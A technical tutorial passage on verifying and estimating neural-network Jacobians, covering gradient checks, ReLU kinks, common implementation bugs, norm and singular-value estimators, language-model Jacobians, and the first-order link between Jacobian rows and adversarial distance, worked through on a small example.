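Code that computes a Jacobian can return an array of the right shape with the wrong numbers. Sometimes the cause is a bug in the library. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (2023) describes a tool that automatically tests PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow. It found 173 bugs, and developers confirmed 144, including 107 related to automatic differentiation. The mistake is probably more often in the user's code. Three tests catch many of these errors, and none of them needs the full matrix.

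### Comparing with finite differences

The most direct test is to move the input slightly and measure how the logits change. Pick a random direction u of length 1 and a small step h, and compute

(f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h

This central difference approximates the forward-mode product Ju. In the worked example at x = (1, 1), take u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = 0.1. The logits are (1.12, 4.20) at x + hu and (0.88, 3.80) at x − hu, so the central difference is (1.2, 2.0), which equals Ju.

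PyTorch's `gradcheck` function runs this test. According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), the default version estimates the whole Jacobian by finite differences, one column at a time, and compares every entry with the reverse-mode result. This takes two evaluations of the network per input number, or 301,056 for an ImageNet photograph. The fast version picks random vectors u and v and compares v·(Ju), computed by finite differences, with (vJ)·u, computed by reverse mode. It needs only two evaluations and one backward pass.

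The step size h should be neither too large nor too small. A large step increases the truncation error, which comes from the function's nonlinearity and scales as h². As the step shrinks, rounding error grows as 1/h, because the two logit vectors become nearly equal and their difference keeps few correct digits. The two errors roughly balance when h is the cube root of the machine precision, about 0.005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.000006 in 64-bit, for inputs and outputs of ordinary size.

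The copy of `gradcheck` in Caffe2's *Python API* has a default step of 10⁻⁶, a relative tolerance of 10⁻³ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵. These settings suit only 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic with that step, the derivative of the example's class-2 logit with respect to x₁ comes out as 5.96 instead of 6, so correct code fails the test. The simplest fix is to convert the network and the input to 64 bits before testing.

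When a test fails, it helps to repeat it with several step sizes. In *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023) plot the discrepancy against the step size h. As h shrinks, the discrepancy falls at the expected rate until rounding error dominates, but if the derivative is wrong, it levels off earlier. With central differences, this method revealed a relative error of only 10⁻⁸.

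A ReLU network is linear within each region, so a large step causes error only if it crosses into another region. In the example, the finite difference from (1, 1) along (0, 1) is exactly (3, −2) for any h below 1. At h = 1.2 the third unit switches on, and the finite difference becomes (3.17, −1.92), which no longer matches the first-order prediction. A large network has so many units that even a small step may cross a few boundaries, which is another reason to use 64-bit arithmetic and a small h.

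A test with one random direction can miss a small error. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, it will usually miss an error in a single entry if the error is smaller than about a thousandth of the Euclidean norm of that entry's row. Repeating the test with five or ten directions helps, and for a small network it is practical to compare every entry.

### Comparing forward mode with reverse mode

For any vectors u and v, v·(Ju) must equal (vJ)·u, because both are the same product with the brackets in different places. In the example, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 2), forward mode gives Ju = (1.2, 2.0), so v·(Ju) = 1.2 + 4 = 5.2. Reverse mode gives vJ = (10, −1), so (vJ)·u = 6 − 0.8 = 5.2.

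Geophysicists have long used this dot-product test on programs that multiply by a large matrix and by its transpose. The Stanford Exploration Project's *Dot-product test for validity of an adjoint* recommends it for showing that two such programs are precisely consistent. The two sides seldom agree to the last digit because rounding depends on the order of operations, so the test needs a tolerance. The tolerance can be tight because there is no step size to choose. PyLops, a Python library for linear operators, uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ by default.

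The test is most useful for a custom layer with separately written forward and backward rules. Hückelheim and colleagues suggest splitting the function into parts and using a different mode for each, which shows where an inconsistency lies. But they warn that both modes can return the same wrong derivative. If a line of code cuts the connection between input and output, both return zero and the test passes.

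### Multiplying the Jacobian by the input

A ReLU network without biases has a third check that is even simpler. Multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every pre-activation by t, so no unit switches and the logits are also multiplied by t. The network is therefore linear, with no constant term, along the ray through x, and

J(x)x = f(x)

In the example, J(1, 1) = (−2 + 3, 6 − 2) = (1, 4), which equals the logits. If the rows and columns were swapped, the product would be (4, 1). Convolutions, skip connections and max pooling preserve the equality between the product and the logits, while tanh and layer normalisation break it.

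In a network with biases, the logits should equal J(x)x plus, for each bias, the bias times the derivative of the logits with respect to it. Suppose the example's third unit had a bias of 2. Its pre-activation at (1, 1) would be 1, so the unit would be on and the logits would be (3, 5). J would have rows (−6, 5) and (4, −1), so J(x)x would be (−1, 3). The derivative of the logits with respect to the bias would be (2, 1), so the bias term would be 2·(2, 1) = (4, 2), and (−1, 3) + (4, 2) = (3, 5).

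This test covers only the direction x, so it complements the random directions but can't replace them. All three tests fit in a few lines, using the function `f` and the weights from the earlier PyTorch code:

```python
from torch.func import jvp, vjp

W1, W2 = W1.double(), W2.double()
x = torch.tensor([1., 1.], dtype=torch.float64)
u = torch.randn_like(x)
u = u / u.norm()
v = torch.randn(2, dtype=torch.float64)
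h = 1e-6

logits, Ju = jvp(f, (x,), (u,))
_, backward = vjp(f, x)
vJ, = backward(v)
Jx = jvp(f, (x,), (x,))[1]

(f(x + h*u) - f(x - h*u)) / (2*h) - Ju   # below about 1e-8
v @ Ju - vJ @ u                          # about 1e-15
Jx - logits                              # zero: no biases
```

### Derivatives at kinks

At x = (1, 2) the pre-activation of the example's third unit is −2 + 2 = 0, so the input lies on the boundary between two linear regions, a kink where the Jacobian does not exist. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX still return a matrix there because they set ReLU'(0) = 0. That matrix is [[−2, 3], [6, −2]], the Jacobian on the side where the unit is off, and its spectral norm is 7. On the side where the unit is on, the Jacobian is [[−6, 5], [4, −1]] and its spectral norm is 8.68.

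Of the three tests, only the finite-difference test fails at this point. Forward and reverse mode agree because both use the same slope for the third unit. Both matrices also pass the check against the logits, because each maps (1, 2) to (4, 2). Along (0, 1), however, the finite-difference test gives (4, −1.5), the average of the slopes on the two sides, while automatic differentiation gives (3, −2). Shrinking h does not remove this mismatch, but moving x slightly off the boundary does.

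In this case the function has a kink, and the software returns the correct Jacobian for one side of it. Automatic differentiation can also be wrong where the function is smooth. The function relu(t) − relu(−t) equals t, so its derivative is 1. At t = 0 the chain rule gives ReLU'(0) + ReLU'(0), which is 0 because standard software sets ReLU'(0) to 0. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, use this example to show that no choice of ReLU'(0) is always right. Setting it to 1/2 gives the right derivative for this function, but relu(relu(t)) − relu(−t) also equals t, and there ReLU'(0) would have to be (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

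The cause, according to Bolte and Pauwels (2020) in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, is that automatic differentiation acts on programs, not functions. They write ReLU as relu(t), as relu(−t) + t, and as the average of the two. All three are the same function, but TensorFlow returns 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively for the derivative at zero.

Such errors in the computed derivative provably occur only on a set of measure zero, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing there. The proof covers functions made of finitely many smooth pieces of a standard kind, including ReLU networks with the usual losses. Integrating the computed derivative along the straight line between two inputs also gives the exact change in output, whatever value the software uses at the kinks.

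Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) reach a similar result in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*. They prove that automatic differentiation gives the right answer for almost all inputs if the pieces and the boundaries between them are analytic (equal to their own Taylor series nearby), and they know of no function in practical use that breaks this condition. A proof was necessary because the argument people often give, that kinks are harmless because they are rare, does not cover every network. A layer that always outputs 1/2, followed by relu(y − 1/2), puts every input on a kink, though automatic differentiation still gives the right answer in that case.

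These theorems concern real numbers, and the numbers a computer can represent are themselves a set of measure zero. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) constructs a program whose computed derivative is wrong at every number a computer can represent. It also shows that if every unit has its own bias, automatic differentiation is correct wherever the network is differentiable.

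That result is about derivatives with respect to the weights and biases, and it does not extend to the input-output Jacobian. For example, when both biases are 0, the kinks in relu(t + b₁) − relu(−t + b₂) cancel and the function equals t. Its derivative with respect to t is therefore 1, but the software returns 0 at t = 0. The theorem does not apply at this point because a change in b₁ moves only one unit off its kink, so the derivative with respect to b₁ does not exist.

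How often does a computation land exactly on a kink? Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, drew 1,000 random sets of weights for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 256 units and compared ReLU'(0) = 0 with ReLU'(0) = 1:

| Precision | Weight sets with any difference | Mini-batches affected | Median change when affected |
|---|---|---|---|
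| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 117 times the gradient's length |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 times |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | none |

The effect is rare for any one batch, but large when it occurs. It also affected training in 32 bits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the test accuracy of a convolutional network without batch normalisation fell once ReLU'(0) was more than about 0.1 from zero. The standard choice of 0 worked best. All these measurements are of weight gradients. I expect the input-output Jacobian to depend on precision in a similar way, since the cause is the same rounded pre-activation.

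Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, has kinks that real images hit far more often. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, points to the uniform areas of MNIST images, where all the values in a patch are equal. For four equal values, the standard rule assigns the whole derivative to the first, giving (1, 0, 0, 0), while another valid rule splits it equally, giving (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The second vector is half as long, so the measured size of J can depend on how the library breaks ties.

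A practical check is to add tiny random noise to the input and recompute J. If the norm jumps, a kink is nearby. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) offers a more systematic tool for JAX, which finds the branches a program nearly took and returns the gradient for each. For the class-2 logit at (1, 2), the gradients would be (6, −2) and (4, −1). The number of branch combinations can double with every unit near its kink, and some combinations may not occur at any nearby input, so the tool suits small functions better than whole networks.

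### Common mistakes and how they show

Most wrong Jacobians have more ordinary causes:

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in training mode | J for one image changes when the other images in the batch change |
| Dropout left on | Two runs at the same input give different Jacobians |
| Logits summed over a batch whose examples interact | J differs from the result for a batch of one in test mode |
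| Loss averaged over the batch | The loss gradient shrinks in proportion to the batch size |
| Rows and columns swapped | J has shape d × C, and J(x)x fails or gives the wrong logits |
| Image axes not flattened | The Frobenius norm is right but the spectral norm is wrong |
| Low precision | The result changes in 64 bits, and small entries become exactly zero |
| Detached operation | J is zero, but finite differences are not |
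| Rounding operation | J is zero, and so are finite differences until h exceeds the rounding step |

Batch normalisation in training mode can substantially change the computed Jacobian. Suppose a hidden unit has the values 3 and 7 on a batch of two images. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the layer outputs −1 and 1. If the 3 becomes a 4, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the outputs are still −1 and 1. The derivative through this unit is therefore zero, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator, whereas in test mode it would not be.

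A finite-difference test on the same training-mode function would pass, because zero is the correct derivative of that function. The test checks the derivative against the code it came from, which may not implement the intended network. It is therefore safer to compute the finite differences with the prediction code that will run in practice, starting from a raw image.

Axis mistakes are easy to miss because some norms do not depend on how the entries are arranged. For an MNIST image, `jacrev` returns an array of shape 10 × 1 × 28 × 28. Reshaping this array does not change its Frobenius norm, but the spectral norm is meaningful only after the last three axes are flattened into 784 columns. Transposing the resulting matrix changes neither norm, but it swaps the largest row sum with the largest column sum.

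An all-zero Jacobian usually means that the library has no record of the output depending on the variable being differentiated. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to calculate the Jacobian matrix of a neural network?*, a user got only zeros because the function ignored its argument and always evaluated the model on the same stored data. Calling `detach` or converting to NumPy inside the function has the same effect. The user's network was a single linear layer, which is a good first test case because J must equal the weight matrix at every input.

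Code that rounds pixels to 256 levels also gives zeros, because the output becomes a staircase whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Hückelheim and colleagues describe the same problem in functions that look up their values in a table. Finite differences with steps much wider than a stair recover the overall slope, which is closer to what a robustness study needs. A zero can also occur without a bug, because the loss gradient of a very confident network can round to zero.

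### Units of the input

A correct Jacobian can still mislead if its units are unclear. Image networks usually take normalised pixels, which the code computes by subtracting a mean from each raw value and dividing by a standard deviation, such as 0.225. Subtracting the mean does not affect the derivative. If raw pixels run from 0 to 1, dividing by 0.225 makes the Jacobian with respect to raw pixels 1/0.225 ≈ 4.44 times the Jacobian with respect to normalised pixels, by the chain rule. If raw pixels run from 0 to 255 instead, the Jacobian with respect to them is 255 times smaller than in the 0 to 1 case.

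For a network whose Jacobian has norm 10 in normalised units, the same sensitivity reads as follows:

| Input units | Norm of J | Size of an 8-level change in one pixel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | 10 | 0.139 | 1.39 |
| Raw, 0 to 1 | 44.4 | 0.0314 | 1.39 |
| Raw, 0 to 255 | 0.174 | 8 | 1.39 |

The product is the same in every row because the network has not changed. Published norms are comparable only when they use the same input units, and a norm should be multiplied only by a perturbation size in those same units. The easiest way to avoid confusion is to put the normalisation inside the function `f`, so that J is always the derivative with respect to raw pixels. This also handles colour images correctly when each channel has its own standard deviation.

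Image resolution changes the norm too. Suppose someone doubles the width and height of every image by repeating pixels, and the network begins by averaging each 2 × 2 block back into one pixel. The logits stay the same, but each entry of J becomes four entries, each a quarter as large. The Frobenius and spectral norms both halve, while the ∞-to-∞ norm, the largest absolute row sum, doesn't change.

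## Estimating norms and singular values of large Jacobians

The best way to measure the size of J depends mainly on the number of outputs. With ten classes, ten backward passes give the whole matrix, and standard linear algebra then gives every norm. With a thousand classes, or an output as wide as a language model's hidden state, it usually takes less computation to multiply J by a few vectors without forming the full matrix.

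### Few outputs

When J has fewer rows than columns, its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. For an MNIST digit classifier, JJᵀ is 10 × 10, while JᵀJ is 784 × 784 and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. In the worked example, JJᵀ has rows (13, −18) and (−18, 40), and its eigenvalues are again 49 and 4.

Forming JJᵀ loses precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in JJᵀ is around 10⁻⁷ of its largest eigenvalue, which hides any singular value of J smaller than about 1/3,000 of the largest. This hardly affects the spectral and Frobenius norms, but the smallest singular values are better computed by decomposing J directly in 64-bit arithmetic.

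### The Frobenius norm from random projections

Pick a random row vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, and compute vJ with one backward pass. The squared length of the result is

‖vJ‖² = vJJᵀvᵀ = Σ_ij v_i v_j (JJᵀ)_ij

Now average over all directions of v. The terms with i ≠ j average to zero, because v_i is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the other entries are. The squares v_i² add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/C. What remains is 1/C times the sum of the diagonal entries of JJᵀ, and that sum is the squared Frobenius norm. Therefore

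‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vJ‖²

and C‖vJ‖² is an unbiased estimate from a single backward pass, however many classes there are. To get a uniformly random v, draw C independent Gaussian numbers and divide by the length of the resulting vector.

Hoffman and colleagues use this estimate in a training penalty and also derive its variance. In terms of the singular values σ, it is

2C/(C + 2) · Σσ⁴ − 2/(C + 2) · (Σσ²)²

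In the worked example, the estimate C‖vJ‖² is 2·4 = 8 if v lies along the weaker singular direction and 2·49 = 98 if it lies along the stronger one. Its variance is (2401 + 16) − 2809/2 = 1012.5, so a single estimate has a standard deviation of 31.8 around the true value of 53.

The paper's equation (7) and Algorithm 1 are the versions to use in code, because equation (8), which replaces the expectation with an average over samples, omits the factor C. Code based on equation (8) would understate the squared norm by a factor of ten for MNIST and a thousand for ImageNet.

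Hoffman and colleagues also show that the variance is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value. This limits the standard deviation to about 1.22 times the true value for ten classes, and to less than 1.42 times for any number of classes. The variance reaches its bound when the Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value. If all C singular values are equal, any v gives the exact answer.

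Most Jacobians fall in between. Let k = (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, which is roughly the number of singular values that contribute substantially to Σσ². The relative variance is then 2(C/k − 1)/(C + 2), or about 2/k when C is much larger than k. A 1,000-class network with 50 equal singular values and 950 zeros would have a relative standard deviation of 19%. Hoffman and colleagues speculate that the variance may shrink further when there are many classes. By this formula, it does so only if many singular values are similar in size.

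Averaging over 100 images with similar norms, using one projection per image, reduces the error to a tenth of the error for one image. The error in the batch mean is then at most about 12% for ten classes. To estimate an average over a test set, it is more efficient to use one projection on each of many images than many projections on a few, because the images also differ.

Making the vectors perpendicular to each other helps when estimating the norm at a single image. In the example, v and a perpendicular vector give estimates of 53 + e and 53 − e for some e, and their mean is exactly 53. In general, C perpendicular vectors give the exact norm, so more than C are never needed.

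The square root should come after the averaging. In the example, averaging √(2‖vJ‖²) over many random vectors gives 6.87 instead of the true norm of 7.28, because the square root compresses large values more than small ones.

Some programs instead use a vector of random signs, with every entry +1 or −1. The squared length of vJ is then an unbiased estimate without multiplying by C. In the example, it is either 17 or 89, with a standard deviation of 36. Unnormalised Gaussian entries also give an unbiased estimate, but its standard deviation is 69.5. Mixing up these conventions, for instance by multiplying by C when using random signs, gives a norm that is wrong by a factor of √C.

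### The spectral norm by power iteration

A random vector seldom points in the direction that J stretches most, so the spectral norm needs a search. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use power iteration, a standard method for finding the largest singular value of a matrix, and apply it to J through alternating forward and backward passes:

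1. Pick a random input direction u of length 1.
2. Compute Ju with a forward-mode pass. Its length is the current estimate.
3. Start a backward pass from Ju, which gives Jᵀ(Ju).
4. Rescale the result to length 1, call it u, and go back to step 2.

Starting from u = (1, 0) in the worked example, step 2 gives (−2, 6) and step 3 gives (40, −18). The estimates are:

| Rounds completed | u | Length of Ju |
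|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 6.325 |
| 1 | (0.912, −0.410) | 6.995 |
| 2 | (0.896, −0.444) | 6.99996 |

The true values are (0.894, −0.447) and 7.

Every u is a mixture of J's singular directions, and each round multiplies each part by the square of its singular value. Here each round multiplies the two parts by 49 and 4, so the unwanted part shrinks by a factor of about 12 relative to the other. The error in the norm depends on the square of the unwanted part, so it shrinks by a factor of about 150.

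The ratio of the two largest singular values therefore determines how fast the method converges. If the second is 99% of the first, it takes about 115 rounds to reduce the unwanted part tenfold. This slow convergence affects the norm estimate much less than the direction, because J stretches any mixture of the top two directions by a factor within 1% of the maximum. If the two values are equal, the norm estimate still converges, but the top direction is not unique. If the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to the top direction, as (1, 2) is in the example, the estimate stays at 2, but a random start has probability zero of being exactly perpendicular.

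The Jacobian stretches no unit vector by more than its spectral norm, so power iteration can only underestimate that norm, apart from rounding error. Stopping too early therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. A simple check is to double the number of rounds or restart from another random direction and see whether the estimate rises.

We can also bound the spectral norm of J without any passes through the network. ReLU slopes are never larger than 1, so the norm is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. In the example, these are √15 for W₁ and √6 for W₂, so the bound is √90 ≈ 9.49. The actual norm is 7 at x = (1, 1) and 8.68 in the steepest region. The bound is the same at every input, and as Roth and colleagues point out, it can be arbitrarily loose. If each of 20 layers made it too large by a factor of 1.5, the product would be too large by a factor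 of more than 3,000.

The estimates of both norms fit in a few lines of PyTorch:

```python
import torch
from torch.func import jvp, vjp

def frobenius_squared(f, x, samples=1):
    z, backward = vjp(f, x)
    total = 0.
    for _ in range(samples):
        v = torch.randn_like(z)
        v = v / v.norm()
        total += z.numel() * backward(v)[0].pow(2).sum()
    return total / samples

def spectral_norm(f, x, rounds=20):
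    _, backward = vjp(f, x)
    u = torch.randn_like(x)
    u = u / u.norm()
    for _ in range(rounds):
        Ju = jvp(f, (x,), (u,))[1]
        u = backward(Ju)[0]
        u = u / u.norm()
    return jvp(f, (x,), (u,))[1].norm()
```

Here `z.numel()` is the factor C. Both functions accept an image without flattening it, because they only use lengths of vectors.

### Several singular values at once

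Power iteration keeps only the latest direction, while the Lanczos method, which Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950, keeps them all and finds the best combination. In the example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.912, −0.410) span the plane, so after one round the method returns both singular values, 7 and 2, exactly. For a large J, it gives good estimates of the top few singular values. It also handles nearly equal singular values better than power iteration, because the number of rounds it needs grows with one over the square root of the relative gap between them, rather than one over the gap.

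This method needs extra memory to store the directions, and rounding errors can produce false duplicate singular values unless the program repeatedly makes the directions perpendicular again. SciPy's `svds` function handles this and needs only functions that multiply a vector by J and by Jᵀ.

Randomised decomposition is more parallel, because its forward passes can run as one batch and so can its backward passes. To find the top 20 singular values, it multiplies J by about 30 random input vectors, finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the 30 results, and uses those as starting vectors for 30 backward passes. The singular values of the resulting 30-row matrix approximate the largest ones of J. In the example, a single random vector, (1, 0), gives an estimate of 6.94 for the largest singular value. The method works well when the singular values beyond the first 20 are small. Otherwise,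 an extra round or two of forward and backward passes improves the estimates.

### Other norms

The 2-to-∞ norm of J is the most that any single logit can change per unit of Euclidean distance that an attacker moves the input. It equals the length of the longest row of J, which is √40 ≈ 6.32 in the example. Computing it directly takes one backward pass per class.

Roth and colleagues extend power iteration to any p-to-q norm by using a different rescaling after each pass. For the 2-to-∞ norm, this means computing Ju, finding the logit that changed most, and using its row of J as the next u. The search can get stuck on the wrong row. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, show this for the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose norm is 2. With probability 0.295, the second entry of the random starting vector is more than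 twice as large as the first, and the method then picks the second row, stays there and returns 1.

On the worked example, the same method always succeeds. If it picks the shorter row, (−2, 3), a step along that row changes the logits in proportion to (13, −18), so the next round switches to the longer row. But the version for the ∞-to-1 norm can fail on this example. From u = (1, 1), its estimate stays at 5, although the true norm is 13, and about 21% of random starts give this wrong value. Using five independent random starts reduces the failure probability to about 0.04%.

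Tsyganov and colleagues avoid the search by estimating the squared lengths of all the rows at once. These squared lengths are the diagonal entries of JJᵀ. To estimate them, their method, TwINEst, draws a vector v of random signs, computes JJᵀv with one backward and one forward pass, and multiplies the result by v entry by entry. Each entry of the product is the squared length of a row plus noise that averages to zero.

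In the example, v = (1, 1) gives (−5, 22) and v = (1, −1) gives (31, 58). These average to (13, 40), the true squared lengths of the rows. A single sample can be far from the true values, and even negative, but both samples correctly rank the second row as longer. TwINEst uses the averaged samples only to choose a row, then computes that row's length exactly with one more backward pass. The resulting norm is exact if TwINEst chose the longest row and too small otherwise.

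The number of samples needed to guarantee the right row depends on Δ, the difference between the two largest distinct squared row lengths. For TwINEst, this number grows as 1/Δ². In the example, where Δ is 27, the guarantee requires 16 samples for 95% confidence, although one sample always suffices there. TwINEst++ uses a third of its samples to find the dominant directions of JJᵀ, computes their contribution to the diagonal exactly, and estimates the rest from random signs. The number of samples its guarantee requires grows as 1/Δ. When Δ is tiny, choosing the second-longest row instead of the longest hardly changes the answer.

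With ten classes these estimators are pointless, since ten backward passes give every row length exactly. They become useful when there are many outputs and a few dozen samples are enough. Unlike the rounds of power iteration, the samples do not depend on each other and can run in parallel. For a 1,000-class network, typical costs would be:

| Quantity | Backward passes | Forward-mode passes | Error |
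|---|---|---|---|
| The whole of J | 1,000 | 0 | none beyond rounding |
| Frobenius norm, one projection | 1 | 0 | squared norm right on average |
| Spectral norm, 20 rounds | 20 | 21 | never too large |
| Top 20 singular values, randomised | 30 | 30 | never too large |
| 2-to-∞ norm, TwINEst with 50 samples | 51 | 50 | none if it picks the longest row |

### Jacobians of language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are discrete, so the model's output has no derivative with respect to them. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and a series of layers, or blocks, turns the embeddings into hidden states. Researchers therefore compute Jacobians with respect to embeddings or hidden states. A small step away from an embedding usually reaches a vector that belongs to no token, so a large Jacobian norm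 does not show that someone could fool the model by changing a word.

Some large Jacobians are still small enough to compute exactly. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) did so for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They took 96 texts, including encyclopedia articles, code, poems and recipes, and differentiated the last block's hidden state at one token with respect to the middle block's hidden state at the token before. This gave 768 matrices per model. They fitted power laws to the 100 largest singular values and left out the rest because those might be noisy.

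Their main subject is the Jacobian lens, a tool from Anthropic that averages such matrices over many texts to find which words a hidden state makes the model likely to produce. They show that the singular values of an average Jacobian can be quite different from those of the individual Jacobians. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (7, 2) and (2, 7) both have singular values 7 and 2, but both singular values of their average are 4.5. Similarly, in the worked example, the Jacobians at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have spectral norms of 7 and 5.40, while their average has a spectral norm of only 4.60. Averaging the norms is therefore a better way to measure typical sensitivity than averaging the matrices.

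*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In Llama, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value is about a million in the first five blocks, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle blocks, and rises again to between 100,000 and a million near the end. The JJᵀ method cannot accurately compute ratios of 100,000 or more in 32-bit arithmetic.

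They also measured the effective rank of the product of the blocks' Jacobians. The effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p), where each p is a squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. It equals n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, it is about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together. For OLMo's full product, it is about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training causes most of the narrowing.

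Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end. I think this overstates what effective rank can show. The worked example has an effective rank of 1.31, yet J still doubles the length of a step in its weaker direction. A low effective rank means a few directions dominate, but the others may still have a substantial effect.

The effective rank also affects the choice of estimator. For a 4,096-row matrix with an effective rank of 6.7, a single random projection has a relative standard deviation of at least 55%, so estimating the Frobenius norm takes many samples. Randomised decomposition should work well on the same matrix, because a few vectors capture most of it.

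The Jacobian of an attention layer over a whole text is too large to store, because attention lets every token affect later ones. For 1,000 tokens with hidden states of 1,536 numbers, it would have 2.4 trillion entries and take up 9.4 TB. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) therefore used 50 rounds of power iteration to estimate the spectral norms for the attention layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has hidden states of this width. The spectral norm was above 1 in every attention layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The feed-forward layers process each token separately, which made their Jacobians small enough to compute exactly, and these also had spectral norms above 1 throughout.

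Jaca and colleagues then tested how well such derivatives describe steps of finite size. They added small random changes to an embedding and followed them through the network. The changes grew in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank near the end. In the middle layers, the size of the change was proportional to the size of the initial step raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, close to the exponent of 1 that a Jacobian predicts. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic broke this relation for very small steps.

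Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes a "detached" Jacobian for models of up to 70 billion parameters. He treats certain nonlinear factors, such as the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation layers, as constants while differentiating, so the detached Jacobian does not measure the model's sensitivity to its input. Multiplying these matrices by the embeddings reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, much as J(x)x = f(x) for ReLU networks without biases. Golden finds that a few singular values dominate these matrices too.

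But measuring robustness requires the ordinary Jacobian, because the detached Jacobian does not predict how the output changes when the input changes. For example, many language models replace ReLU with x·sigmoid(x), which has a value of 0.731 and a slope of 0.928 at x = 1. Holding the sigmoid factor constant gives a slope of 0.731 instead. Multiplying that slope by x gives the function's value, but the slope understates the effect of a small change in x by about a fifth.

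Another use of the Jacobian, which takes less computation, is finding which earlier tokens a prediction depends on. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write J_t for the derivative of the model's final hidden state with respect to the embedding of token t. Computing the full J_t would take one backward pass for each entry of the hidden state, so they choose a single direction v in hidden-state space and score each token by the length of vJ_t. This score measures how far, at most, a small step of fixed length in the token's embedding can move the hidden state along v. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, because it returns the derivative of the hidden state's component along v with respect to every embedding.

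The choice of v determines what the score measures:

- The Semantic Scope uses the weights that turn the hidden state into the logit of one chosen word. The score is then the sensitivity of that logit.
- The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to the hidden state alters the whole predicted distribution most. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good.
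- The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself. A longer hidden state in the same direction makes the prediction more confident, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

In one example, the Semantic Scope traced LLaMA-3.2's prediction of "liberal" to the token "Columbia" and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with the effect of removing tokens for six models on two datasets. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

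## How the Jacobian predicts adversarial vulnerability

An attacker fools a classifier by moving the input until another class has the largest logit. The Jacobian gives a first-order estimate of how far the input must move, and the estimate is exact in the worked example.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Let c be the predicted class and k a rival class, and write J_c and J_k for their rows of J. After a small change δ, the gap between the two logits is approximately

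z_c − z_k + (J_c − J_k)δ

The prediction changes when this gap reaches zero for some rival class k. If the attacker has a limit on the Euclidean length of δ, the shortest step that closes the gap points opposite to J_c − J_k. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the gap by ‖J_c − J_k‖, so the distance to the boundary is about (z_c − z_k)/‖J_c − J_k‖.

In the example at x = (1, 1), the gap is the margin of 3, and the row difference is (6, −2) − (−2, 3) = (8, −5). Its length is √89 ≈ 9.43, so the distance is 3/9.43 ≈ 0.318. The step (−0.270, 0.169) leads to (0.730, 1.169), where both logits are 2.045.

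If the attacker's limit is measured in another norm, the formula uses the dual norm of the row difference instead of its length. The dual norm of a vector w is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm 1. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and ∞-norm are duals of each other.

Under an ∞-norm limit, every input may change by up to ε. The attacker changes each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the gap, and the effects add up to ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Under a 1-norm limit, the attacker does best to put the whole change into the input whose entry of w is largest in absolute value.

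| Limit on δ | Dual norm of (8, −5) | Distance | Point reached | Pre-activation of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 9.43 | 0.318 | (0.730, 1.169) | −0.292 |
| ∞-norm | 13 | 0.231 | (0.769, 1.231) | −0.308 |
| 1-norm | 8 | 0.375 | (0.625, 1) | −0.25 |

The two logits tie at all three points. At each point, the third unit is still off and the other two are still on, so the point is in the same linear region as x. Every other point within the stated distance is also in that region, so no other direction has a closer adversarial example, and the estimates are exact.

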